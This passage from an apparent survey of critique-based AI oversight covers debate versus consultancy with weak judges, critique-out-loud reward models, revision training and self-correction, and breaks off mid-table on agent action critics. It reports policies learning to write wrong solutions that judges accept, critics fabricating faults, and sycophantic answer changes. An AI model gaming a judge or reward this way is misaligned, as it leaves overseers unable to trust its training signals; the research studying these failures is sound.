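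However, good evidence may stop helping over time. Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment later, when the people in their pool had more practice and their unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the full output with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. If a company measures how much a critic helps new labellers, its estimate could be wrong a few months later.

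*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) offers more hopeful evidence that opposing arguments can help people correct a mistaken belief. Participants judged claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, and about half started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% in another group, which heard from a single model arguing for one side.

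But this baseline was easier to beat than open consultancy. The researchers assigned the single model its side, and it defended the false claim half the time, so people who always agreed with it would have scored only 50%. The debate group also started about ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which an oversight method beat open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model, and none of these 2026 studies provides one.

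### From better labels to a better policy

Critiques may help labellers catch more flaws, but McAleese and colleagues only assumed that this leads to a better policy. They warned that critics may remove some human biases from the labels but add consistent new ones.

The new biases could outweigh the benefit. Suppose three labellers each mislabel 20% of answers, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote among them is then wrong about 10% of the time. Now suppose all three use the same critic, which reduces each labeller's error rate to 15% but leads them all to make the same mistakes. The majority vote is now wrong 15% of the time, even though each labeller is more accurate than before.

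One of CriticGPT's published critiques suggests what such a shared mistake might look like. A user asks for a function that returns a file from a permitted folder, and the critique correctly identifies a security hole in ChatGPT's answer. It also includes the complaint that the function opens the file only for reading, although the user never asked to write to it. If labellers routinely accepted comments like this, the policy would learn to add unrequested features.

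The closest later experiment replaces the labellers with a model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge saw either the solution alone or the solution and a critique, written by the model being trained, arguing that the solution was wrong. Both versions used the answer key only to measure results. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with critiques and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for training directly on the answer key.

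The larger difference came later in training. Without critiques, the policy learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer when it had critiques, though some of this may be due to slower training, because the version with critiques used a learning rate four times lower. The critiques also needed a word limit, because in early runs without one they grew long and led the judge to reject almost everything.

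This supports the claim that critiques lead to a better policy, but only when the judge never tires and the problems have definite answers. Nobody appears to have published the equivalent experiment with people, which would mean having them label the same answers with and without critiques, then training a policy on each set of labels.

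## Critiques given to a model that assigns the reward

During reinforcement learning, a policy produces far more answers than people could review, so a model usually assigns the reward. That model can use critiques much as a labeller does. It may write its own critique before scoring the answer, or developers may give it one from a separate critic.

### Writing a critique before the score

An ordinary reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a number without writing anything. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, had the model write a critique first. Their model has two output layers on the same network, one for text and one for scores. Given a prompt x and an answer y, it writes a critique c and then computes a score r(x, y, c) from all three. Training minimises

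L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺, c⁺) − r(x, y⁻, c⁻)) + λ · L_text,

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and c⁺ and c⁻ are their critiques. The first term is the usual reward-model loss with critiques added to the input. It is 0.69 when the two answers have equal scores and falls to 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by two points. L_text is the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the example critiques, and λ sets its weight. Without this term, the model could lose its ability to write critiques while it learned to score.

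Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model, wrote the example critiques and decided which answers were better. Ankner and colleagues first trained their model to imitate these critiques. They then had it write its own critique of every answer and used those for the joint training. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, this raised accuracy over ordinary reward models by 4.7 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.8 points for a 70-billion-parameter one. When they used the larger model's critiques in the joint training instead, accuracy fell by 5.6 and 3.0 points, leaving the smaller model less accurate than an ordinary reward model. The likely reason is that the finished model has only its own, weaker critiques to use and must learn how much to rely on them.

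The results were weaker when the models picked the best of 16 answers. Critiques raised the chosen answers' win rate against a fixed opponent by 1.8 points for the smaller model and 0.9 for the larger. Llama 3.1 405B also judged this test, so part of the gain may come from matching that model's preferences more closely.

A model can write different critiques of the same answer, and its score varies with them. Ankner and colleagues therefore tried sampling up to 16 critiques and averaging the scores:

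score = (r(x, y, c₁) + … + r(x, y, c_N)) / N.

If only half the critiques notice an error, a score from a single critique depends on luck, while the average reflects both halves. But averaging improved accuracy only on reasoning questions, by at most 0.7 points. On those questions, accuracy improved consistently only for answers of one or two sentences, and for longer answers it fell with more than eight critiques. Averaging can't help when most of the critiques share a mistake.

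In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek extended the idea by having the model choose its own criteria. In its method, self-principled critique tuning, the model writes principles suited to the question, criticises each answer against them, and then scores the answers. For example, it might prioritise accuracy in a legal summary and warmth in a birthday poem. Reinforcement learning trains the model to write the principles and critiques together. Because separate runs can produce different principles, DeepSeek combined the scores from many runs and used a second model to discard poor runs.

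### Filtering a model's own critiques

Critique-out-Loud needs a larger model to write the example critiques, so a company can't use it to train its best model. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses only critiques that the model wrote itself. Its method, Critic-RM, starts from pairs of answers where the better one is already known, usually from human preferences.

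1. The model writes ten critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10.
2. The researchers discard the pair unless the preferred answer has the higher average score.
3. The model then either rates the remaining critiques, so that the researchers can keep the best two for each answer, or merges them into summaries.
4. Training makes two passes through the data. The first trains only critique writing. During the second, the weight on critique writing falls from 1 to 0.1, and the weight on predicting preferences rises from 0 to 0.9.

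Step 4 uses this schedule because critique writing improves with repeated training on varied examples, but reward models tend to overfit when trained on the same comparisons more than once.

Critic-RM, starting from Llama 3.1 70B, scored 89.6% on RewardBench using summaries and 90.5% using ratings. Trained on the same comparisons, a standard reward model scored 86.4% and a Critique-out-Loud model scored 87.6%. Llama 3.1 405B, prompted to act as a judge, scored 84.1%. The paper's headline gain of 3.7% to 7.3% is measured against both the standard reward model and the prompted judge, and seems to be a relative change. The gains over the standard reward model were 3.2 and 4.1 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from safety questions, where accuracy rose by more than 10 points, compared with 1 to 3 points on reasoning.

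The filter in step 2 tests critiques only by their scores, so a critique that ranks the right answer higher for a bad reason still passes. Step 3 might remove it, but that step relies on the judgement of the model that wrote the critique.

### Right verdicts with wrong critiques

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measured how often this happens. In one of its examples, a judge correctly prefers the first of two accounts of the French Revolution. Its critique states that both are factually accurate and that the first is better structured, but the human critic preferred the first because the second contained historical errors.

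Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where its verdict was correct, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 34%, and a small model trained specifically as a judge in 44%. Correct solutions to mathematics problems very rarely contained flawed reasoning. A judge choosing between two answers can guess correctly half the time, whereas bad reasoning seldom produces the right number. These models date from early 2025, and the measure may overstate how often their critiques are flawed, because it counts a critique as flawed if it doesn't match the human one, even if it makes a valid point that the human missed.

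A sound critique is useful for training only if the score depends on it. The Critique-out-Loud results suggest that it does, since training the model on different critiques changed its accuracy so much. But the score might depend on the critique's tone rather than its content. A developer could test this by replacing the critique with an equally harsh one that alleges a flaw the answer doesn't have, and checking whether the score changes.

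Training on verdicts alone can make the problem worse, because it rewards a bad critique whenever the verdict happens to be right. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, make this criticism of most judges that write critiques, including DeepSeek's. The remedy in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* was to use this reward for a judge's output:

- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right
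- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and the critique makes the same main points as a human critique

Human critiques are scarce, so the researchers trained a second model to predict the bonus for examples without one. They had to keep updating this model because the judge's critiques changed during training, which made the predictions less accurate. For a 7-billion-parameter judge, the bonus raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, which doesn't match its seven scores.) The critiques also became less formulaic. They used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 without the bonus, and relied less on words such as "comprehensive" and "clear". A policy trained briefly with this judge won 52% of comparisons against one trained with the verdict-only judge, and lost 39%.

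On 49 hand-labelled examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified whether a critique was sound 73% of the time without a human critique, and 92% of the time when it could compare the critique's main points with a human's. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 49% and 86%. The sample is small, but it suggests that the models' accuracy depended heavily on the human critiques.

Li and colleagues use human critiques to train a model that writes a checklist of points a good critique should cover. A second model marks each point as covered correctly, missing or misstated. With m, u and e as the number of points in each group, the critique's quality is

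q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique that covers two of four points, misses one and misstates one has q = 4/7, or 0.57. Leaving out the misstated point would raise q to 0.67, so omitting a point scores better than getting it wrong. As before, the judge is rewarded for its critique only when its verdict is right. If all its attempts at a comparison reach the wrong verdict, it tries again with the marked checklist but isn't given the right verdict. Li and colleagues had human critiques for only 12,000 of their 60,000 comparisons, and their judges beat those trained on verdicts alone on all seven benchmarks. However, the formula counts only points on the checklist, so a false alarm about something else lowers the judge's reward only if it leads to the wrong verdict.

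*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) sets a stricter standard by comparing the judge's reasons with a human's one at a time, instead of measuring overall similarity. *ConsistRM* (2026) sets a looser one that needs no human critiques. It rewards the model's critiques that most resemble its other critiques of the same input. This makes the judge more consistent, but if most of its critiques miss a flaw, the one that catches it could go unrewarded.

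### A separate critic for a weaker judge

A judge that writes its own critiques can only report flaws it can find, so it may need a critic as strong as the policy when the policy is stronger than the judge. Elasky and colleagues tested this arrangement by having a strong model, the proposer, solve a problem and a copy of it, the critic, state whether it agreed with the solution and why. The two then argued their positions for two rounds, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic was free to agree, whereas many debate experiments assign each side a position.

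The main baseline was open consultancy, in which the judge hears only the proposer. The judge could see the whole problem and solution with or without the critic, so the critic couldn't help just by revealing hidden information. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. Hidden tests or an exact answer determined whether each solution was right.

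Elasky and colleagues measured the judges by macro-F1, because accuracy flatters a judge that nearly always gives the same verdict. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything is 70% accurate. For each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", F1 is

2h / (2h + a + b),

where h is the number of solutions that rightly received the verdict, a is the number that wrongly received it, and b is the number that should have received it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. The judge that accepts everything has an F1 of 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

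| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solved alone (proposer / judge) | Change in macro-F1 from debate, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
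| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate helped three of the five judges considerably and made no clear difference to the other two. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain, at least for code. A second consultant, with its own solution and defence, made no significant difference to the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse.

### One critique was nearly enough

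Elasky and colleagues also tried showing the judge only the solution, or the solution and the critic's opening statement with no further argument. Each cell in the next table gives wrong solutions accepted, then correct solutions rejected, as percentages of all verdicts.

| Judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
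| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 9.2 / 0.0 | 8.3 / 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 19.2 / 0.8 | 18.5 / 0.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13.0 / 3.7 | 13.5 / 4.6 | 14.9 / 3.2 | 13.5 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.3 / 13.8 | 13.3 / 10.3 | 11.1 / 11.4 | 14.9 / 7.5 |

For the three judges that benefited, debate reduced false acceptances by 7.3 to 10.0 points compared with consultancy and hardly changed the number of correct solutions they rejected. Because most solutions were correct, these figures obscure the share of incorrect ones that the judges accepted. That share was roughly 50% to 70% with consultancy and about 22% to 47% with debate.

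The further rounds of argument added almost nothing. For these three judges, the verdicts after one critique and after a full debate agreed 94% to 99% of the time. On the programming problems, a single critique cost 2.1 cents per problem for the larger Qwen pair, compared with 5.9 cents for a full debate. Rebuttals might still be useful in training debaters, which the experiment didn't test.

Part of debate's gain over consultancy came from a weak consultancy baseline. The researchers had instructed the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through the code itself. When they removed these instructions, the larger Qwen judge's macro-F1 with consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77, while its score with debate hardly changed, so the gain halved to 7.3 points. The instructions seem to have led the judge to invent faults. In one case, it rejected a correct program for writing to position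 −1 of a list, which in Python means the last item, even though the previous line prevented this and both proposer and critic had correctly described how the code worked. But the gpt-oss judge did worse without the instructions, so developers would have to test the wording for each judge.

### When a critique helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and that the judge must check the critic's claims instead of accepting and summarising them.

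Critiques seem to help more when the critic is better than the judge at classifying solutions; it isn't enough for checking to be easier than solving. All the proposer models were better at recognising right solutions than at producing them, including the two whose critiques didn't help. But in those two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying solutions. Another test supports this explanation: when the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model that also served as critic, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The gain shrank because the new judge did much better with consultancy alone, while the score with debate barely changed.

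A programming problem about trees shows how a good critique can help a judge. A tree is a set of linked points branching from a root, and a subtree is a point together with everything below it. The task was to build a tree of n points whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program rejected only totals below n, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked it out for itself and tried n = 3 and s = 3, which neither debater had tested. The smallest total for three points is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the program had accepted an input for which no tree exists.

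The gpt-oss judge received an equally useful critique but did not act on it. A program printed 4 for n = 0, when the right answer was 1. The critic correctly warned that the program failed on this input, though it misreported the output. The judge wrote in a table that the code handled n = 0 separately, which it did not, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

To see how common such behaviour was, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' correct verdicts. The three judges that benefited from debate did their own checking in at least 91% of cases when a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of cases with consultancy, 31% with debate and 16% when it saw a single critique. The smaller Qwen judge also checked less with a critic present. Nobody compared these ratings with human ones, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large to be explained by small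 errors in the review.

Checking matters because critics also make things up. On code, 3.0% to 10.7% of all solutions were correct but the critic objected to them. In one example, the critic traced a correct program but left out a line that updated a counter, so it predicted the wrong output. When the proposer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated its faulty trace. A judge that cannot run the code could easily accept that trace. False alarms were much rarer on the puzzles, at 0.8% to 1.7%, perhaps because the example grids quickly expose a made-up rule.

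Yet where debate worked, the judge's final verdicts were about as accurate as the critic's. The Qwen critic assessed 89% of the solutions correctly, and its judge assessed 88% correctly after a full debate. For Gemini the figures were 91% and 92%, and for Opus 78% and 81%. A developer could have used the critic's verdict as the reward and done about as well. The reason to keep a separate judge is that the critic may not always be honest, but the instructions in this experiment told critics that they would win by assessing the solution correctly.

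The evidence for the two conditions is also limited. There were only five pairs of models, and both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the results can't show whether meeting just one would have been enough. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) suggests checking both conditions before relying on a critic. A developer would label a small sample of the intended tasks, compare the critic's accuracy with the judge's, and read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

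Both kinds of task have answers that a program can check. In trials on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models sometimes reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps. A critic that objected to those steps would have been right about the reasoning but wrong about the answer. Elasky and colleagues hope that critiques will help with research proposals and experimental plans, where one hidden assumption can ruin the whole plan, but they haven't tested this. They also didn't train a policy on the judges' verdicts, which Kenton and colleagues did with mathematics problems.

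### Why false acceptances do more damage

Elasky and colleagues regard false acceptances as the more serious error, because they teach the policy that flawed work is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. Suppose a policy can solve 60% of its problems. One judge accepts no wrong answers but rejects 20% of right ones at random. The policy then earns an average reward of 0.48 and can earn more only by solving more problems. Another judge accepts every right answer, but also accepts any wrong answer with a certain convincing mistake. The policy then earns 0.6 by trying to solve the problems and 1.0 by always making that mistake. The second judge might make fewer errors at the start of training, but it rewards the policy for learning to make the mistake that causes them.

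However, rejecting right answers does some harm. GRPO scores answers relative to each other, so if four of eight answers to a problem are right and the judge rejects one of those four, that answer gets a score of −0.77, the same as the wrong ones, and training makes it less likely. Random rejections mostly slow the policy's learning, since its other right answers are still rewarded. But if the judge always rejects an unfamiliar method, the policy will learn to avoid it, and if the judge rejects every answer to a hard problem, the policy learns nothing from that problem.

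A judge with a higher macro-F1 is therefore not always better for training. Seeing a critique along with the solution, rather than the solution alone, cut Claude Opus 4.5's errors from 37% of verdicts to 20%. All of the improvement came from fewer false rejections of correct solutions, which fell from 21% of verdicts to under 1%. False acceptances rose from 16% to 19%. That difference is only about four puzzles and could be chance, but it leaves open whether the critique would have made the judge's verdicts safer to train on.

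## Training a model on the revisions a critique prompts

Critiques can also reach the policy through the revisions they prompt. The loop has five steps:

1. The policy answers a question.
2. The critic criticises the answer.
3. The policy reads the critique and writes a revision.
4. A filter discards revisions that don't seem to be improvements.
5. Training makes the policy more likely to write something like the revision at the first attempt, with no critique to read.

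The simplest form of step 5 is to have the policy imitate the revision. Developers can also pair the revision with the first answer and train the policy to make the revision more likely and the first answer less likely.

A policy might improve its answers just as much by simply trying again, so the revisions a critique prompts should be compared with second attempts made without one.

### Revising without a critique

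In 2022, Saunders and colleagues compared revisions a model wrote using a critique with revisions it wrote from the original answer alone. A single critique gave no clear advantage. Critiques helped only when the model wrote several and used the one it rated most helpful. Writing eight revisions without a critique and picking the best seemed to work even better. The results were noisy, and small models hardly improved with either method.

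Anthropic trained a model on revisions the same year, in *Constitutional AI* (2022). In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then criticises its answer because the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and revises it to advise against the hacking. Anthropic repeated this for about 183,000 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, with four revisions per answer, each guided by a principle picked at random from a list of 16. It then trained a fresh model on all the revisions, unfiltered, together with ordinary helpful answers. People who compared the two models found the new one less harmful but also less helpful than the one that wrote the revisions.

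Anthropic also tried skipping the critique and asking for the revision directly. Critiques made small models' revisions less harmful, but made no noticeable difference for large models. Many of the largest model's critiques were inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were usually improvements anyway, probably because the request for a revision already told the model to remove anything harmful, unethical or illegal. Anthropic kept the critiques mainly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

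### A small critic for larger models

In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a separate critic for mathematics. The critic had 3 billion parameters and improved the answers of models with up to 14 billion. It helped the larger models little on easy problems but substantially on harder ones. The gains were larger when an answer key restricted its critiques to wrong answers.

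The critic was small, but GPT-4o, a much stronger model, wrote the example critiques it was trained on, often working from a correct solution or a description of the error. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can learn to criticise a larger one if it is trained on critiques from a stronger model. This approach isn't possible when the policy is already the strongest model available.

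Xi and colleagues also used critiques to train an 8-billion-parameter policy. The usual method, which they call self-improvement, is to sample many answers and train on the correct ones. This yields many solutions to easy problems but few to hard ones. They had the wrong answers critiqued and revised, and also trained on the correct revisions. The resulting policy solved 31.3% of problems from MATH, compared with 20.2% for ordinary self-improvement. Part of that gain came from making more attempts at hard problems, and without those extra attempts the policy solved 27.9%.

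They also ran the comparison that many later studies lack, by training a model to revise its answers without a critique.

| Test | Revision without a critique | Revision with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (easier) | 54.2% → 60.1% | 54.8% → 63.3% |
| MATH (harder) | 18.1% → 24.2% | 17.2% → 24.3% |

On MATH, a second attempt without the critic raised the score by 6.1 points, and one with the critic raised it by 7.1. The critic's advantage was larger when each model answered five times and only its most common answer was scored. The model with the critic then got 30.7% of the problems right, compared with 26.1% for the model revising alone.

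### Weak critics and strong learners

The method that Jin and colleagues use to train a strong policy with a weak critic, on-policy critique distillation, works as follows:

1. For each training question, the current policy writes eight answers.
2. The weak model writes a critique of each.
3. The policy revises each answer using its critique.
4. The example stays in the training set only if the revision is correct and the critique also passes a rubric for being relevant and useful.
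5. After training on the examples that remain, the updated policy writes new answers and the process repeats.

The rubric is there because a policy can reach the right answer without any help from the critique. Unusually, the policy never imitates the revision, which serves only to test the critique. Training goes back over the original answer and compares the policy's predictions with and without the critique. For a question x, an original answer y and a critique f, the loss is

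L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) ),

averaged over the training set. Here y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before token t, and π gives the policy's probability for each possible next token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they match. The version that reads the critique stays fixed as the teacher, and training moves the other version towards it.

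The list function shows what this does. The faulty version and the correct one are identical up to `[[]`. Suppose that at this point the policy gives an 80% probability to `]`, which leads to the bug, and 20% to `for`, which leads to the correct version. After reading the critique, it gives 10% and 90%. The loss at this token is

0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.9) ≈ 1.36,

and training reduces it by moving the 80% towards 10%. At tokens where the critique makes no difference, the loss is close to zero. The policy therefore learns which part of the answer to change, whereas a single score would apply to the whole of it.

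In tests that Jin and colleagues ran before any training, weak critiques added only two correct answers on AIME but raised accuracy on IFEval from 61.6% to 72.1%. IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions, using a program to check requirements such as a word limit. On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, a 3.8-billion-parameter critic raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy only from 50.5% to 52.0%, or about three questions out of 198.

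Training had similar results. On IFEval, the policy's accuracy without critiques rose from 61.6% to 68.7%, so it kept about two thirds of the gain from critiques. The other experiment used 129 GPQA questions for training and 121 for testing, with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a 1.7-billion-parameter critic. Accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% after the sixth round of training, then fell to 39.3% by the tenth. The paper reports the peak as its result, but a round chosen for having the best test score of the ten may have scored well partly by chance. The final gain of about one point is too small to be good evidence of improvement.

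### How much the critique contributes

The filter needs an answer key, which is the first difficulty for the claim that a weak critic can supervise a strong policy. A developer with a key could instead train the policy on its own right answers, and Jin and colleagues report no such training run for comparison. The filter also accepts a critique of an answer that was already right, as long as the revision is also right. On a test where the policy starts at 62%, many critiques will pass whatever they contain, and only the rubric can remove them.

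The larger gap is that the paper doesn't compare these revisions with ones written without a critique. The main table does include runs with deliberately bad critiques, and IFEval accuracy with these was still 68.3%, well above the 61.6% for first answers. This suggests that much of the gain came from having a second attempt, but the result is hard to interpret. As the paper describes the procedure, the researchers picked the worst critique from as many as there were attempts. With one attempt there was only one critique, so the "best" and "worst" critiques should have been the same.

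The results for 16 attempts, where a question counts as solved if any attempt is right, give a fairer picture.

| Test | No critique or revision | Worst critique | Each answer's own critique | Best critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 83.8% | 83.3% | 90.4% | 92.4% |
| IFEval | 77.8% | 88.0% | 90.8% | 90.9% |

With the worst critiques, about four fifths of the gain remained on IFEval but none remained on GPQA, so the content of the critique does seem to matter on hard science questions. However, the researchers picked the best and worst critiques by whether they had previously fixed or spoiled an answer to the same question, which again requires an answer key.

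A judge model can replace the answer key. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) used one for creative writing, where no key exists. The judge compared each revision with the original, and they trained the policy on the pairs in which the judge rated the revision better. Over several rounds of training both policy and critic, the policy's score on a writing benchmark rose from 72.3 to 76.7. The result depends on how well the judge recognizes better writing, since a revision that only looks better would also pass.

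Kim and colleagues also varied the critic and the reviser separately. A larger critic wrote critiques that a judge rated more highly, but the same policy gained little more from them on average. When they kept the critique the same and used a larger model to revise, the gain was much bigger. A capable reviser can improve an answer without following the critique, so Kim and colleagues reward their critic only when the revision improves the aspect the critique addressed.

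The evidence for critiques is better in tasks with many steps. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to shop online, carry out household tasks, run simulated experiments and search for information. With the same training budget, a 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 77.9 when trained with critiques and 70.6 with ordinary reinforcement learning. The search task improved most, from 33.3 to 47.3. The critic was as large as the policy and saw the score of each attempt before criticising it, so it had information that a weak supervisor would lack. It also had to keep training, because a frozen critic became less useful as the policy's mistakes changed.

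### Second attempts without outside information

If second attempts explain much of the gain, it matters what a model can achieve through intrinsic self-correction, which means reviewing its own answer without an answer key, tools or another model. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* and found that the results depend on the task. The table shows results for two of the model families on logic puzzles like 3-SAT, multiple-choice reasoning questions from BBEH, and expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). All figures are percentages of the whole test.

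| Model | Test | Right at first | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Logic puzzles | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BBEH | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | HLE | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Logic puzzles | 97.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | BBEH | 84.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | HLE | 34.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

On the logic puzzles, a model can check its answer clause by clause, and it almost never changes a right answer to a wrong one. On the other tests, revisions correct about as many answers as they spoil. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed more than three quarters of its right answers on HLE to wrong ones, probably because many of them had been guesses.

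Some apparent self-correction has nothing to do with reasoning. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, point out that a grading program marks an answer wrong if it can't find one in the text, for instance because the model ran out of space. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are unreadable, and the second attempt makes eight of them readable and correct. Accuracy rises by eight points even if the model never changed its mind. They divide the change in accuracy into three parts:

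total change = change where both answers are readable + gain from answers that become readable − loss from right answers that become unreadable.

Only the first part can be evidence of better reasoning, and for models with 4 to 12 billion parameters it was close to zero. Smaller models changed their answers, often for the worse. In a small test of two much larger models, the first part was exactly zero in all five comparisons, though total accuracy rose by as much as 27.5 points. To check that format was the cause, Chen and colleagues took reasoning the models had already written and forced a readable answer from it. This removed a median of 71% of the difference between the total change and the first part.

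Models that reason at length before answering already do much of their checking as they reason, and it seldom changes the outcome. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight such models on mathematics and found that over 90% of their reflections only confirmed an earlier answer, while usually under 2% corrected a wrong one. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five failed answers by checking them afterwards, all by changing the formatting.

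These results do not rule out a benefit from a critic that supplies something the policy lacks. They also mean that a rise in accuracy after revision is poor evidence of a good critique, unless the same experiment includes revisions made without a critique and counts unreadable answers separately.

### Right answers turned wrong

If a policy gets a share a of its answers right, and revision fixes a share r of the wrong ones and spoils a share d of the right ones, accuracy changes by

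(1 − a) · r − a · d.

Suppose revision fixes 30% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. A policy that starts at 60% accuracy gains nine percentage points, since revision fixes 12 answers in every 100 and spoils three. A policy that starts at 90% loses 1.5 points, because only ten answers in every 100 are wrong, so revision fixes three and spoils an average of 4.5. Revision can therefore start to do harm as the policy improves, just as following a critic's verdicts can. Filtering against an answer key would remove the spoiled answers, but without a key they can end up in the training data.

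In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to revise their answers only when they should. The feedback came from fixed templates rather than a critic. The templates challenged the answer, asked the model to verify it, or agreed with it, and none contained any information about the problem. Even a strong model could lose accuracy after this feedback. On a set of biomedical questions, Qwen3-max's accuracy fell from 51.2% to 48.8%. It corrected 4.7% of all answers but changed 7.0% from right to wrong, which was nearly one in seven of the answers it originally had right.

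An ordinary reward for the final answer treats a policy that fixed its mistake the same as one that was right all along. Xu and colleagues gave each of the four possible outcomes its own reward:

| First answer | Second answer | Their name for it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correction | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | Robustness | +0.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Sycophancy | −1.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Boundary | −0.1 |

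The penalty for staying wrong is small because a larger one made the policy change its answers too readily. On three sets of science questions, a 9-billion-parameter model rewarded only for its final answer corrected 3.9% of answers and made 3.7% wrong. With the four rewards, and some tuning of how they were applied in training, it corrected 8.1% and made 1.7% wrong. The complete system did better overall, correcting 13.5% and making 4.6% wrong, but it includes a second model that reasons about the candidate answers before choosing one.

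Under these rewards, a policy scores higher by answering wrongly and then correcting itself than by being right twice, so it could learn to get its first answer wrong. Xu and colleagues mainly trained the second answer, which should limit this. The accuracy of first answers didn't fall consistently, but it hardly rose either. For the 9-billion-parameter model it went from 45.3% to 46.6%, so the model had learned to review its answers without getting much better at writing them.

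### Critiques of an agent's actions

An agent that uses tools can't always undo its mistakes, such as refunding the wrong purchase. In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore have a critic review each action before the agent carries it out. The critic looks for invented information, broken rules and the wrong choice of tool, and the agent revises any action the critic rejects.

To train the critic, the researchers had a group of larger models label the actions in 2,500 simulated customer service runs for a shop. The larger models could see the correct actions where these were available, but the critic had to learn to judge without them. The researchers then collected new runs with the critic in place, kept those that completed the task, and trained the policy on them. They compared this with rejection fine-tuning, which also trains on successful runs but without critiques.

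The next table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed in all four runs. All the training was on shop tasks, so the airline tasks test whether the skill carries over.

| Agent | Shop, 4B | Shop, 8B | Airline, 4B | Airline, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.1 | 5.2 | 24.0 | 8.0 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 12.2 | 12.2 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
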